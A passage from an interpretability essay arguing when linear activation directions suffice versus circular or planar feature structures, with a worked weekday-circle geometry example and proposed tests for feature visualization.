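Directions can still be useful. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and editing activations, accepts that some representations are not perfectly linear but argues that many high-level features are close enough for practical use. Even the polytope researchers found that directions from NMF mostly had a single meaning across many polytopes. In the weekday experiments, an ordinary direction for early and late times worked where movement around the ring did not.

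Any smooth curve looks straight from close up, so a direction can be accurate for small changes and misleading for large ones. On a circle of days with radius 1, moving 0.1 from Monday in a straight line along the tangent ends only about 0.005 from where moving 0.1 along the circle would end. The distance along the circle from Monday to Tuesday is about 0.9, and moving that far in the straight line ends about 0.39 from Tuesday. Engels and colleagues also consider their circles linear in a broader sense, since each lies in a plane that a few directions can describe.

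The shape of the activations is not enough to separate these views. To test whether magnitude matters, a researcher could scale a feature up and down within the range that real inputs produce. A direction is enough if only the strength of the effect changes, but if the kind of effect changes, the visualization should also specify a region or a length. To test a proposed plane, a researcher could check whether changing both coordinates together produces effects that changing either one alone cannot. If the structure is a continuous curve, real inputs should fall between its known points, and moving the activation there should produce intermediate behaviour. Colour would be a good test case because it varies continuously.

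For feature visualization, the comparison should also include a test with human participants. One group could see the top images for several separate directions, and another group could see the same number of images from around a circle or across a region. Both groups would then predict the network's response to new inputs, including some that produce moderate activations. The more useful description would be the one that led to better predictions.
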